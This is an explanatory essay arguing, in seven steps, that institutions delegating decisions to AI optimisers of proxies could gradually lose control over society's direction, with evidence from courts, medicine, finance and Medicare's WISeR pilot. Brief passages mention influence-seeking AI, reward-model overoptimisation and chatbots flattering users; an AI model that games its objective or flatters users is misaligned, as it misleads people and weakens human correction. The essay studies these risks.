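# Delegating decisions across society to AI optimisers

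## What is being delegated, and the argument in seven steps

An AI decision tool is software that uses artificial intelligence (AI) to score or rank cases, or to recommend or make decisions about them. A case may be a patient, a defendant, a loan application, a plot of land or a draft law. Hospitals, courts, investment funds, planning offices and legislatures have begun to use such tools, mostly for ordinary reasons such as saving time. Each institution chooses for itself. Some researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how AI could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, worry that these separate choices could lead a society's institutions to jointly pursue a goal that nobody chose and that nobody would approve of after thinking it over.

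The concern applies even when every tool works as its makers promised and every institution had a good reason to adopt it. A faulty tool is a simpler problem. If a hospital's software misreads scans, doctors can find the errors and replace the software.

### Tools, objectives and proxies

A navigation app is a familiar AI decision tool. When a driver enters a destination, the app estimates how long each road will take at that hour, compares many possible routes, and displays the one with the shortest predicted travel time. Predicted travel time is the app's objective, meaning the quantity that people build, train or pay a tool to raise or lower. The app is an optimiser because it searches for the option that scores best on an objective.

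The driver wants a journey that is reasonably quick, safe and not too stressful, and perhaps one that does not bother other people much. Travel time is a proxy for all this, a measurable quantity that stands in for what someone really wants. It is a good proxy on most days, but sometimes the app saves forty seconds by routing the car down a narrow lane past a school. The app has not malfunctioned when this happens, because it chose the route with the best score and the school was not a factor in that score.

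Delegation means that a tool's output, rather than a person's own judgement, settles a decision in practice. A driver who follows a navigation app's every turn through an unfamiliar city has delegated the choice of route, even while still steering the car, but a driver who checks the app's suggested route and then takes a different road has not.

Some AI decision tools do no searching when they are used. Hospital software that gives each patient a risk score, for example, only outputs a number. Optimisation still happens in two places. Developers train the software's model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs score well on some measure, such as agreement with past records. The hospital may then treat the highest-scoring patients first, so the software and the hospital's rule together select patients by score. Developers train large language models (LLMs), the kind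 of AI behind ChatGPT, to predict text and then to produce answers that human raters or automatic checks score highly. It is much less obvious what quantity an LLM ends up raising than it is with a navigation app.

### How far use has spread

The strongest models in late 2026 can work as agents, carrying out long, multi-step tasks on their own. They often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. So when institutions hold back from using models, it is less and less often because the models can't do the work.

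In medicine, AI tools read scans, flag patients whose condition may worsen, summarise research and draft clinical notes. The American Medical Association (AMA), in *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, found that 81% of the US physicians it surveyed in 2026 use AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023. The most common uses are research summaries and documentation. According to Fierce Healthcare's report on the survey, *AMA: Physicians' use of AI doubled from 2023 to 2026*, 39% of the physicians use AI to summarise research and standards of care. A summary of the standard of care can influence treatment, even if writing it seems clerical.

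Courts use risk scores in some bail and sentencing decisions, and judges and lawyers use LLMs to search case law and review documents. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey sent to a random sample of 502 US federal judges, of whom 112 replied. More than 60% of those who replied had used an AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% used one weekly or daily. Legal research was by far the most common purpose.

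Investment firms use AI to generate ideas, process data and detect market trends, and lenders use it to assess credit risk. *Most asset managers are using AI* (InvestmentNews, 2026) reported that, of 131 asset managers surveyed by the consultancy Mercer in early 2026, 55% had built AI into at least one investment process and 5% used it for autonomous or semi-autonomous decisions about recommendations or trades. British regulators found a similar split in their own survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2026). About 80% of responding firms had deployed AI agents and 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report on the results, *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). The sample was small, with about 100 firms completing the whole questionnaire.

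In city planning, tools forecast traffic and housing demand, time traffic lights, and help officials compare layouts or sort applications. Even a seemingly technical input, such as a demand forecast, can determine where a road or housing estate stands for decades.

Legislative staff can use LLMs to summarise public comments, compare bills and draft text. Financial regulators also write binding rules, so their use of AI is a partial measure of its use in lawmaking. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 130 central banks and other financial authorities for *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) and found that 33% were piloting AI and 18% were scaling it up. The authorities used it mainly to supervise firms, but also to make policy and write rules.

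These figures measure use, which is not the same as delegation. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, make the same distinction for people who consult LLMs. They count a case as delegation only when someone adopts the AI's output into a consequential decision with little checking, little comparison with alternatives or reduced deliberation. They write that there is not enough evidence to determine how widespread delegation is by that standard. The investment surveys don't show how widespread it is either. A fund manager who has the final say over every trade, but only ever looks at the twenty companies a tool has shortlisted, would not count as giving AI autonomy, even though the tool had decided which companies to exclude.

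### The argument

The concern about the whole system can be put as an argument in seven steps.

1. AI decision tools settle, in practice, many consequential decisions.
2. Each tool optimises a proxy that departs from the purpose of the institution using it.
3. Each institution is right to adopt its tool, given what the others do.
4. The departures add up across institutions and do not cancel, because institutions share models and feed each other's data.
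5. The usual means by which a society notices and corrects a wrong objective become weaker.
6. The resulting system of institutions behaves as if it had a goal.
7. No one endorses that goal on reflection, meaning with full information, time to think and discussion with others.

The conclusion requires all seven steps, so moderate doubts about each one produce a large doubt about the whole argument. As an illustration, a reader who gave each step an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier steps were true, would give the whole argument a chance of about 21% (0.8⁷). Each step can also be partly true, and the steps may hold in finance but not in the courts.

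The idea comes mainly from three works. Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, described a society that gets ever better at achieving what it can measure, while human intentions shape its direction less and less. Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, emphasised competitive pressure, which can keep automation moving in the same direction regardless of which company or AI system carries out each step. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argued that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on human labour and thought. Replacing people therefore also reduces human influence, the degree to which people's considered wishes change what institutions decide.

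None of the seven steps involves an AI that plots, deceives its makers or seeks power. Step 2 requires only that a tool raise its score, as the navigation app does. The second half of Christiano's essay is about AI systems that do seek influence, which would make matters worse, but the seven steps draw only on the first half. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise classes gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk that arises from many agents rather than one.

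Even aligning each system, so that it does what its developers and users intend, may not help much. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) gives the example of an attacker facing an unfamiliar computer system. An aligned model might explain the system's architecture, interpret its logs and adapt some existing code. Each request is acceptable on its own, but together they can remove the obstacle that had made the attack impractical. The example involves misuse, which the seven steps do not require, but it shows that acceptable actions can combine to produce an unacceptable result.

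### What kind of claim each step makes

Steps 1 to 5 are mainly empirical, meaning that observation could show them to be true or false. Steps 6 and 7 need conceptual work first, because it is unclear what would count as evidence for them until someone defines what it means for a group of institutions to have a goal and for people to endorse one.

Step 1 is that tools settle decisions. Supporting it requires evidence of how often people depart from a tool's output and whether they have the time and information to do so. Adoption surveys are a weak substitute for this evidence.

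Step 2, that the proxies depart from the purposes, is partly a factual claim and partly a value judgement. Researchers can often find out what a tool optimises, but reasonable people disagree about what a hospital or a court is for, and the size of the departure depends on the answer. Institutions have always relied on proxies, such as exam grades and arrest counts, but optimisers can search much harder for ways to satisfy them. A clerk may find two or three ways to meet a target without doing the job, whereas an optimiser can try thousands.

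Step 3 is the claim that adoption is individually rational, meaning best for the adopter by its own legitimate aims, given what others do. In theory, such choices can leave everyone worse off. Whether this happens to actual institutions depends on their costs and rivals. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep strict human oversight to fall behind firms that cede control to AI. That is plausible for an investment fund but less obviously true of a court. A court does not lose its cases to a faster court, so the pressure to delegate would have to come from backlogs and budgets.

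Step 4 depends on whether the errors of different institutions are related. If 100 institutions each miss their purpose by a similar amount, in random and unrelated directions, their average error will be about a tenth of a typical single error, because the average of independent errors shrinks with the square root of their number. If instead a quarter of the variance in the errors comes from a common source, the average error stays at about half of a single one, however many institutions join. A shared model could be such a source. In the Cambridge survey, 76% of financial firms used models from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Researchers call this reliance algorithmic monoculture; a plainer name is shared-model dependence. It does not prove that the firms share errors, since they adapt the models and use them for different purposes.

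The other half of step 4 concerns feedback loops, in which a tool's decisions change the data that it or another tool uses for later decisions. A navigation app that diverts thousands of cars onto a side street will then record heavy traffic there. If the city's planning software treats those records as evidence of demand for a wider road, it is relying on traffic that the app sent there while optimising its own proxy.

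Much of the argument depends on step 5, the weakening of correction. Without it, steps 1 to 4 describe a familiar policy failure, which people would notice and repair. There are some reasons to take this step seriously. In the AMA survey, 88% of physicians said they were concerned about skill loss, though this doesn't show that skills have been lost. 凤凰网 reported that in the British survey only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of the AI systems they buy in, and 81% relied mainly on suppliers' assurances about safety. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) suggests that organisations will hand over especially their most contested trade-offs, because a tool replaces political negotiation with a technical output, and that they may then become less able to settle such conflicts themselves. This is a conjecture, and the paper leaves modelling it as an open problem. Gradient Institute's *Scaling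 sameness* adds that when systems share a model, a failure common to all of them can look like agreement, so a second opinion gives false reassurance.

There are also reasons to doubt step 5. *Gradual disempowerment*, by 80,000 Hours, lists the objection that advanced AI may itself help people deal with these problems. Another view, which *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* attributes to Narayanan and Kapoor, treats AI as a normal technology whose effects people and institutions continue to mediate. If so, the ordinary means of correction stay in place and the argument stops at step 4. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. The seven steps do not specify a pace of progress, and steps 1 to 4 could hold with the tools of 2026, but a severe and lasting loss of correction becomes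 less plausible if progress stalls.

Step 6 depends on the definition of a system-level goal, which is an outcome that best predicts the joint behaviour of many institutions, whether or not any of them aims at it. The definition must exclude trivial cases, such as a river having the goal of reaching the sea. Critch declined to treat such processes as agents. Once the definition is fixed, whether a particular set of institutions has such a goal is an empirical question.

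Step 7 does not follow from the other six. People can approve of an outcome that nobody planned. For example, no one designs the pattern of shops in a city, yet most residents are content with it. 80,000 Hours accepts that some futures in which AI systems run society could look like a utopia, but warns that people might hand over control unintentionally and in a way that few of them would endorse. To establish step 7, one would need to know what people would say about the system's goal if they understood it, rather than whether they complain about it now.

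## When a person signs but the machine decides

Step 1 of the argument, that AI decision tools settle many consequential decisions in practice, is hardest to establish in law. A judge, an arbitrator or an authorised official has to sign nearly every legal decision, but can sign one without having made it. A count of signatures would therefore show courts delegating almost nothing to AI, even if they delegated a lot. Measuring how often people sign decisions they didn't make requires a scale with steps between "human" and "machine".

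### Four grades of delegation

| Grade | How the tool's output affects the outcome | If the tool had given the opposite output |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | A person forms a view and treats the output as one consideration among several | The outcome would usually be the same |
| Default | The output takes effect unless a person steps in, and people sometimes do | The outcome would often change, but people would catch many of the clear errors |
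| Delegation in practice | A person has to approve the output and almost always does | The outcome would nearly always change |
| Formal delegation | A rule gives the output effect without anyone's approval | The outcome would always change |

The test, in the right-hand column, is whether the outcome would have differed if the tool had given the opposite output and nothing else about the case had changed. The answer is almost the same for delegation in practice and formal delegation. They differ in whether a rule requires a person to approve the result.

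Nobody can rerun a single case to see whether a different recommendation would have changed the decision, but researchers can estimate this for a group of cases. Suppose a judge hears 100 bail cases, a tool recommends release in 80 of them, and the judge's rulings match the tool's recommendations in 95 of the 100. Such a low override rate is weak evidence by itself that the judge is following the tool, because the cases may be easy ones that both get right. Reversing the recommendations would distinguish the two explanations. If the judge still released most of the 80, the judge was taking advice, but if the judge now detained them, the judge had delegated the decision.

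Delegation is sometimes the right choice. A doctor who prescribes whatever dose a well-tested calculator gives has delegated the arithmetic, and patients are probably safer as a result.

The uses of AI that judges in England and Wales describe are mostly advisory. New Law Journal's *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench* reports that some judges use it to help anonymise judgments. The judge writes the judgment as usual, the AI suggests details to remove, and the judge accepts or rejects each suggestion. Other uses come too late to affect the outcome. The Law Gazette described a family judge who used Microsoft's Copilot, an LLM assistant, to produce two simplified versions of a finished ruling for parents with learning difficulties.

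Summaries that a judge reads before deciding are harder to grade. *Artificial intelligence & justice*, Sargeant's (2026) evidence review for the Nuffield Foundation, describes a tax judge who acknowledged in a September 2025 ruling that Copilot had helped with the case, the first such acknowledgement in a reported ruling in England and Wales. Copilot summarised the parties' documents, and the judge did all the evaluating. The "opposite output" here would be a summary that left out or played down the winning argument. Whether that would have changed the outcome depends on how closely the judge read the original documents. Ji (2026) argues more generally, in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, that AI systems often help define what a decision is about before anyone makes it, for instance by turning need into a predicted cost or merit into a score.

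### Legal limits on automated decisions

UK data protection law distinguishes decisions that rest solely on automated processing from those with meaningful human involvement, as *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) explains. Since 5 February 2026, Article 22C of the UK General Data Protection Regulation has required safeguards for significant decisions about people that use personal data and rest solely on automated processing. The person affected can receive information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards do not apply where a human is meaningfully involved, even if AI materially influenced the outcome.

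Article 22C clearly covers formal delegation and excludes advice. Whether it covers delegation in practice depends on what counts as "meaningful" human involvement. A reviewer who approves everything unread is presumably not meaningfully involved, but the person affected would struggle to show this, because the authority holds the records of how its staff work. The rule also gives organisations a reason to add a human signature, since the safeguards don't apply if the reviewer's involvement counts as meaningful.

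The EU's Court of Justice took a broader view in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to lend. This is close to the test in the table, because the court considered the score's effect on the outcome as well as who formally made the decision.

Huq argues that when AI materially influences a decision by a British public authority, the authority's *Tameside* duty should include checking whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as checking the facts of the case. This duty requires a public authority to take reasonable steps to obtain the information it needs to answer the question before it. It comes from a 1976 case in which the education secretary had ordered a newly elected council to go ahead with its predecessor's plan to replace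 grammar schools. The minister doubted that the council could select grammar school pupils in time, because teachers were threatening not to cooperate, but had not found out whether it could manage without them. The House of Lords, then the highest court, found the order unlawful.

However, courts apply the duty lightly. They mostly let the authority decide what to look into, and intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient. Huq believes this standard can stretch to cover AI. The legal scholar Paul Craig, whom Huq discusses, doubts that it is enough and suggests closer review where AI puts fundamental rights at risk. Even a strict version would leave a gap, because the duty concerns what officials know about a tool, not how much they think for themselves. An official could study an excellent validation report, then approve every recommendation without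 thinking further, and still have a good defence. The duty would make delegation better informed, which is worth having, but might not make it less common.

The Supreme Court of India's draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026), which was open for public comment until 15 July, would bar judges from reaching an outcome through algorithmic decision-making alone. Any AI output on adjudication or sentencing would be advisory only. The draft would also ban courts from using AI to score people's risk of reoffending or of failing to appear, which some US courts do routinely.

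The Indian draft is more permissive about administration. Courts may use AI to prioritise dockets, prepare hearing lists and summarise documents. Officers normally have to verify AI output, but they can skip this if they record their reasons. Purely administrative tools need no prior verification once the court's AI secretariat has certified them as reliable. Yet in a court with a long backlog, the order of the hearing list affects how long a defendant waits in jail for trial. The draft also contains a presumption in favour of responsible adoption, so a court that restricts a tool has to give written reasons.

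### Courts and arbitration in 2026

Judges in England and Wales have had access to Copilot since April 2025. Sargeant's review mapped 45 AI tools in use or development across civil, family and administrative justice in the UK, and found public evaluations of only a small minority. Official guidance treats human oversight as the main safeguard, but Sargeant found no evaluation of a UK deployment that examined whether the oversight works. No UK study had measured the effects on people whose cases went through an AI-assisted process. Evaluators had mostly asked staff how much time they saved and whether they liked the results.

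Natalie Byrom, a former technology adviser to the courts service, examined the family courts in *Delegated by default?*, a report for the Nuffield Family Justice Observatory. Byrom uses "delegation" differently, to mean the government handing the delivery of digital justice services to private companies. Hilborne (2026) reports in *Family law AI tools “could make conflict worse”* that Byrom attributes this shift, which nobody chose as a policy, to tight budgets, the disappointing results of a £1 billion court digitisation programme and the rapid arrival of generative AI. Of eight companies that an industry tracker listed as providing family law services, Byrom judged that only three plausibly offered dispute resolution, and legal services regulation covered none of them.

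Byrom also found that judges' uses of Copilot had emerged piecemeal, through guidance and speeches, even though Microsoft said people should not use it in ways that could affect someone's legal status or rights. This suggests that a court could move from taking Copilot's advice towards delegating decisions to it without anyone choosing to make that change, although the finding does not show that Copilot has settled any family case.

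People who go to court without a lawyer are using LLMs too, so a judge who doesn't use AI may still be deciding between two sets of AI-written arguments. Byrom warns that chatbots tend to agree with their users, which could make people less willing to compromise in disputes that the family courts are trying to calm.

An official appears to have signed at least one decision that nobody had checked. *AI in the family courts*, a family lawyer's newsletter by julia507, describes how the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, refused an asylum claim by relying on a policy document said to confirm that a woman could safely return to Morocco. A senior judge found that the document appeared never to have existed and that the refusal letter bore the hallmarks of AI use. If AI did write the letter, a person signed a decision without looking up its central evidence. The judge caught this one, but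 a single case cannot show how many similar letters went unchallenged.

Arbitration, in which the parties to a dispute agree to let a private decision-maker settle it, has gone further than the courts in delegating decisions to AI. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) now offers an "AI arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) described it as the first tool that a major arbitral institution has deployed to generate awards (arbitrators' decisions). The AAA trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards, and its use is voluntary.

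According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page, the parties submit their material and check the AI's summaries of it. The AI then identifies the issues and writes an analysis, which the parties can correct. A human arbitrator reviews the analysis, evaluates the outcome and issues the award. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the service had not yet issued an award as of March 2026 and was expected to expand to other kinds of cases later that year.

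The AAA advertises "100% human judgment" alongside cost savings of 35–45%. These claims are in some tension, because if the savings come from arbitrators doing less of the analysis themselves, they will also be less able to notice when the AI's analysis is wrong. Still, this is a relatively benign place to try the idea, since both parties can correct the AI's account of their own case and, unlike a defendant in a bail hearing, must agree to the process.

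### Whether people follow the output

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a tool's output even when other evidence, including one's own judgement, contradicts it. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, came close to running the opposite-output test. They had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with help from what was supposedly an AI system, and planted wrong suggestions in some of them. The most experienced radiologists graded about 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. No patient's health was at stake, so the radiologists may have been less careful than usual, but many were clearly letting the tool decide.

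Judges have behaved differently, at least with the older risk scores that some US courts use for bail. Kentucky began requiring judges to consider such a score in 2011. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) found that the requirement increased releases only slightly, and that the changes in bail-setting faded as judges returned to their old habits. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose whether judges saw the risk report in each of nearly 1,900 cases. *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (Imai et al., 2023) found that seeing the report had little overall effect on the judges' decisions. By the standard in the table, these scores were advice with little influence.

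People who have the power to overrule an algorithm may use it badly. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) estimates that 90% of the bail judges in its sample did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

The evidence on officials is also mixed. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants saw a prediction that conflicted with other evidence, and were no more likely to follow it if it came from an algorithm than from a human expert. However, the civil servants took part shortly after a national scandal over the tax authority's use of a discriminatory algorithm, which may have made them unusually wary. A tool can also influence people who don't just copy its answer. In an online experiment with 2,140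 members of the public, Green and Chen (2021) found that showing people a risk score made them give risk more weight in their decisions.

The findings on judges may not carry over to LLMs. A risk score is a single number that addresses a question judges are used to answering themselves. An LLM can summarise the file, list the issues and draft the reasons. If it leaves something out, the judge can notice only by reading the documents that the summary was meant to replace.

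### Why delegation is hard to take back

People who rely on a tool may also lose some of the skill they would need to overrule it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI at four centres in Poland that had introduced such software. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of those performed in the three months before the software was introduced, and in 22.4% of those performed in the three months after.

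Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the drop. But the study was observational, and the patients examined without AI may have differed between the two periods in ways the researchers' adjustments missed. Three months is also too short to show whether the skill would keep declining or come back with practice.

If the effect is real, a hospital can move down the table without changing any of its rules. The software begins as advice to doctors who would have found most growths anyway. As they get worse at finding growths unaided, more outcomes depend on whether the software marks the right spot. The doctor still holds the instrument and signs the report, but is less able to tell when the software has missed something.

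There is no comparable study of judges. Sargeant notes that judges and lawyers worry about deskilling and over-reliance, but that nobody has tested these worries in the UK. Legal judgement may hold up better than the ability to spot a faint growth on a moving image, or it may fade more slowly, and less visibly because nobody measures how often judges miss an argument.

An institution that adopts a tool to save money may also cut the staff who used to do the work, then take on a caseload that it can handle only with the tool. Giving up the tool would then mean hiring and training people while a backlog builds up. A court that uses privately owned software also depends on the supplier's prices and updates. India's draft regulations sensibly provide for an emergency and fall-back protocol, but it will work only if there are people who can still do the job.

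### The case that adoption is slow

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the main reason to doubt step 1. It argues that organisations adapt slowly to what AI can do, especially where mistakes are dangerous. In earlier work, the two had collected about 50 cases of organisations using predictions to make decisions about people, and found that most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. The paper also cites a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in its developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Experiences like that make institutions cautious, and regulators add further delays. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to keep control, though not necessarily by checking every output. Audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs can limit a system that no one supervises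 case by case.

Much of the 2026 evidence supports them. Most of the US federal judges who answered Jaitley and colleagues' survey used AI less than weekly, if at all. Months after its launch, the AAA's AI arbitrator had yet to issue an award. Scotland's courts service said in 2025 that it was neither using nor considering AI for any judicial decision-making.

But the pressure to adopt AI is growing. *Courts cannot be left behind in AI rush, says minister* (Rose, 2026) reports a UK justice minister's warning against a two-tier system in which leading law firms use the latest AI while the courts remain "stuck in the analogue age". The incoming head of civil justice in England and Wales promised a "cautious but positive" approach (Rose, 2026, *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*). Sargeant concludes that the justice system is deploying AI faster than anyone can independently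 evaluate its effects.

General-purpose LLMs also weaken one of the reasons for expecting slow adoption. The limits on adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe work best on tools introduced for a stated high-stakes purpose. A hospital that buys a sepsis predictor knows it is buying a medical tool and can demand evidence that it works. Judges received Copilot as an office assistant and later found legal uses for it, so no one had to approve a separate product for summarising evidence before a ruling.

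On present evidence, step 1 is probably false of judges' final rulings. It is more plausible for officials who handle many similar cases under time pressure, as in asylum offices or in Medicare's WISeR pilot, where AI helps screen requests for treatment and a clinician must approve any refusal. It is also plausible for smaller decisions made before a ruling, such as which documents a judge reads closely and which case comes up first.

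## The gap between what a tool maximises and what it is for

Step 2 of the argument is that each tool optimises a proxy that departs from the purpose of the institution using it. Medicine is a demanding test of this claim because doctors largely agree that they are trying to help people live longer and suffer less, and they can often check whether a treatment helped. Judges and city planners can rarely check their decisions in this way. If proxies depart seriously from purposes even in medicine, they probably do so elsewhere too.

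### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once a government relies on them to control the economy. People now usually state Goodhart's law as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. The paper's examples involve wind speeds, school tests and cobras, but medicine has examples of all four.

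In regressional Goodhart, choosing the highest scorers partly selects for luck. Suppose a health system chooses surgeons by last year's survival rates, and half of the variation in those rates is chance. Surgeons who scored ten points above average will, as a group, be only five points better than average. The health system gets worse results than it expected, but it still gets better surgeons than it would by choosing at random.

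In extremal Goodhart, the proxy tracks the goal within the usual range but not outside it. People with type 2 diabetes tend to have more heart disease the higher their blood sugar is, so lowering it a long way seemed wise. *Effects of Intensive Glucose Lowering in Type 2 Diabetes* (2008) reports the results of the ACCORD trial, which tested this on about 10,000 patients. The researchers stopped the intensive treatment early because 257 patients with a near-normal blood sugar target had died, compared with 203 with an ordinary target.

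Causal Goodhart occurs when the proxy and the goal are correlated, but changing the proxy does not improve the goal. Heart attack survivors with many extra heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors used to prescribe drugs that suppress the extra beats. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt et al., 1991) reported a trial of two such drugs in patients whose extra beats the drugs did suppress. Of the 755 patients who took a drug, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example from LLM training. If informative answers tend to be long, a model trained on a measure of quality may learn to write longer answers that are no more informative.

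In adversarial Goodhart, other people with their own aims respond to the measure. English hospitals once had to deal with emergency patients within four hours of arrival. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes patients waiting in ambulances outside hospitals until staff were confident of meeting the target.

The variants often occur together. The deaths in the diabetes trial, for example, may have come from both the drugs themselves and the very low blood sugar. Some variants are easier to prepare for than others. Anyone who knows how much of a score is chance can adjust for it, but *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that extremal failures are harder to anticipate, because the relationship between the score and the goal changes sharply as optimisation increases.

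### How pushing a proxy can lower total value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines when optimising an incomplete proxy leaves people worse off than when they started. In the model, people value several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The optimiser's objective includes some of these attributes but omits at least one, and the optimiser keeps raising its score as long as it can.

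An omitted attribute adds nothing to the score, so the optimiser can raise the score by taking whatever resources that attribute uses. The first theorem is that if the process settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level.

That might still be worthwhile overall, but the second theorem gives the conditions under which it is not. Let U(s) be the value that people place on a state of the world s, and call s feasible if it satisfies the resource limit C(s) ≤ 0. The first condition is that, for any level of value u, the feasible states worth at least u form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that a large enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. The second condition is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. If both hold, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes total value below any chosen level.

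Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a social media feed, but it also applies to a clinic. Suppose a clinic values short waits, many patients treated, time for patients' questions, and follow-up care. Its total value is the sum of its scores on these four, and the squares of the scores can total at most 100. A scheduling tool's objective includes only waits and patient numbers. The clinic starts with a score of 1 on each of these two and 7 on each of the other two.

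| Stage | Waits and patient numbers (each) | Questions and follow-up (each) | Tool's score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best balance | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Gains used up | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Tool's optimum | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The tool does a lot of good at first, because the clinic had been neglecting waits and patient numbers. Once the clinic passes the best balance, the tool does harm, and the clinic loses about 12% of its total value as the tool gains the last 1% of its score. A manager who watched only that score would see steady improvement throughout. If the clinic had already been well balanced, the tool would have done harm from the start.

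The loss in this example is limited because no score can fall below zero. In a real clinic, a patient could die without follow-up care, so the loss may be much larger. But the theorem doesn't show that any actual tool optimises to that extreme. Staff, budgets and professional rules usually stop it first.

More hopefully, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the optimiser can keep making things better if people keep updating the objective to cover what currently matters most. This holds provided that the optimiser doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than people can react. The manager in the table would need to add follow-up care to the objective at about the second row. If step 5 of the argument is true, people would lose this remedy.

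### A risk score that predicted cost

The best-documented case of a medical tool with the wrong objective was commercial software that gave each patient a risk score. Many US health systems use such software to choose patients with complex needs for programmes that provide extra nursing and appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined one widely used tool at a large teaching hospital. Unusually, they could see its inputs, its scores and the quantity it predicted, and compare all of these with patients' health.

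A study of the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015 compared the health of patients with the same score. The hospital's system automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be considerably sicker to qualify.

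The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, without using race. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. But the US health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because Black patients had worse access to care. Cost was therefore a poor proxy for comparing the two groups' needs, although it was a reasonable proxy for need in general.

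In a simulation that gave equally sick patients the same chance of selection, the share of Black patients among those identified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Doctors made the final decision on who joined the programme, but their judgement undid only a small part of the disparity.

The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which found the same pattern in its own data on about 3.7 million patients. Together they tried an objective that combined predicted cost with predicted health. With the original objective, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores. The new objective cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. After the study came out, New York's health and insurance regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, the manufacturer's parent company, asking it to either show that the tool did not discriminate or stop using it.

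This is strong evidence for step 2. The tool was good at what it optimised, and thousands of its decisions still picked the wrong people. The case is also encouraging about correction, because changing the objective removed most of the problem without new technology. However, it took outside researchers with rare access to find the problem, and by then hospitals had been using the software for years.

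### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Medicare, the US government's insurance for people who are over 65 or disabled, has traditionally paid for most treatments without requiring doctors to ask first. Private insurers often require this step, called prior authorisation. Since January 2026, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) pilot has extended it to 13 Medicare services, such as steroid injections for back pain, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Doctors can skip the request, but must then pass a review before Medicare pays. Six technology companies carry out the reviews with the help of AI.

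WISeR counts as a case of step 2 because of how the companies are paid. The Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2026), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, pays them a share of the spending they avert. CMS calculates this payment from requests that did not lead to a paid claim, but it pays the regional contractors that normally process Medicare claims for the cost of their reviews. GAO also concluded that WISeR effectively transfers decision-making authority to the companies, because the regional contractors must follow the companies' determinations.

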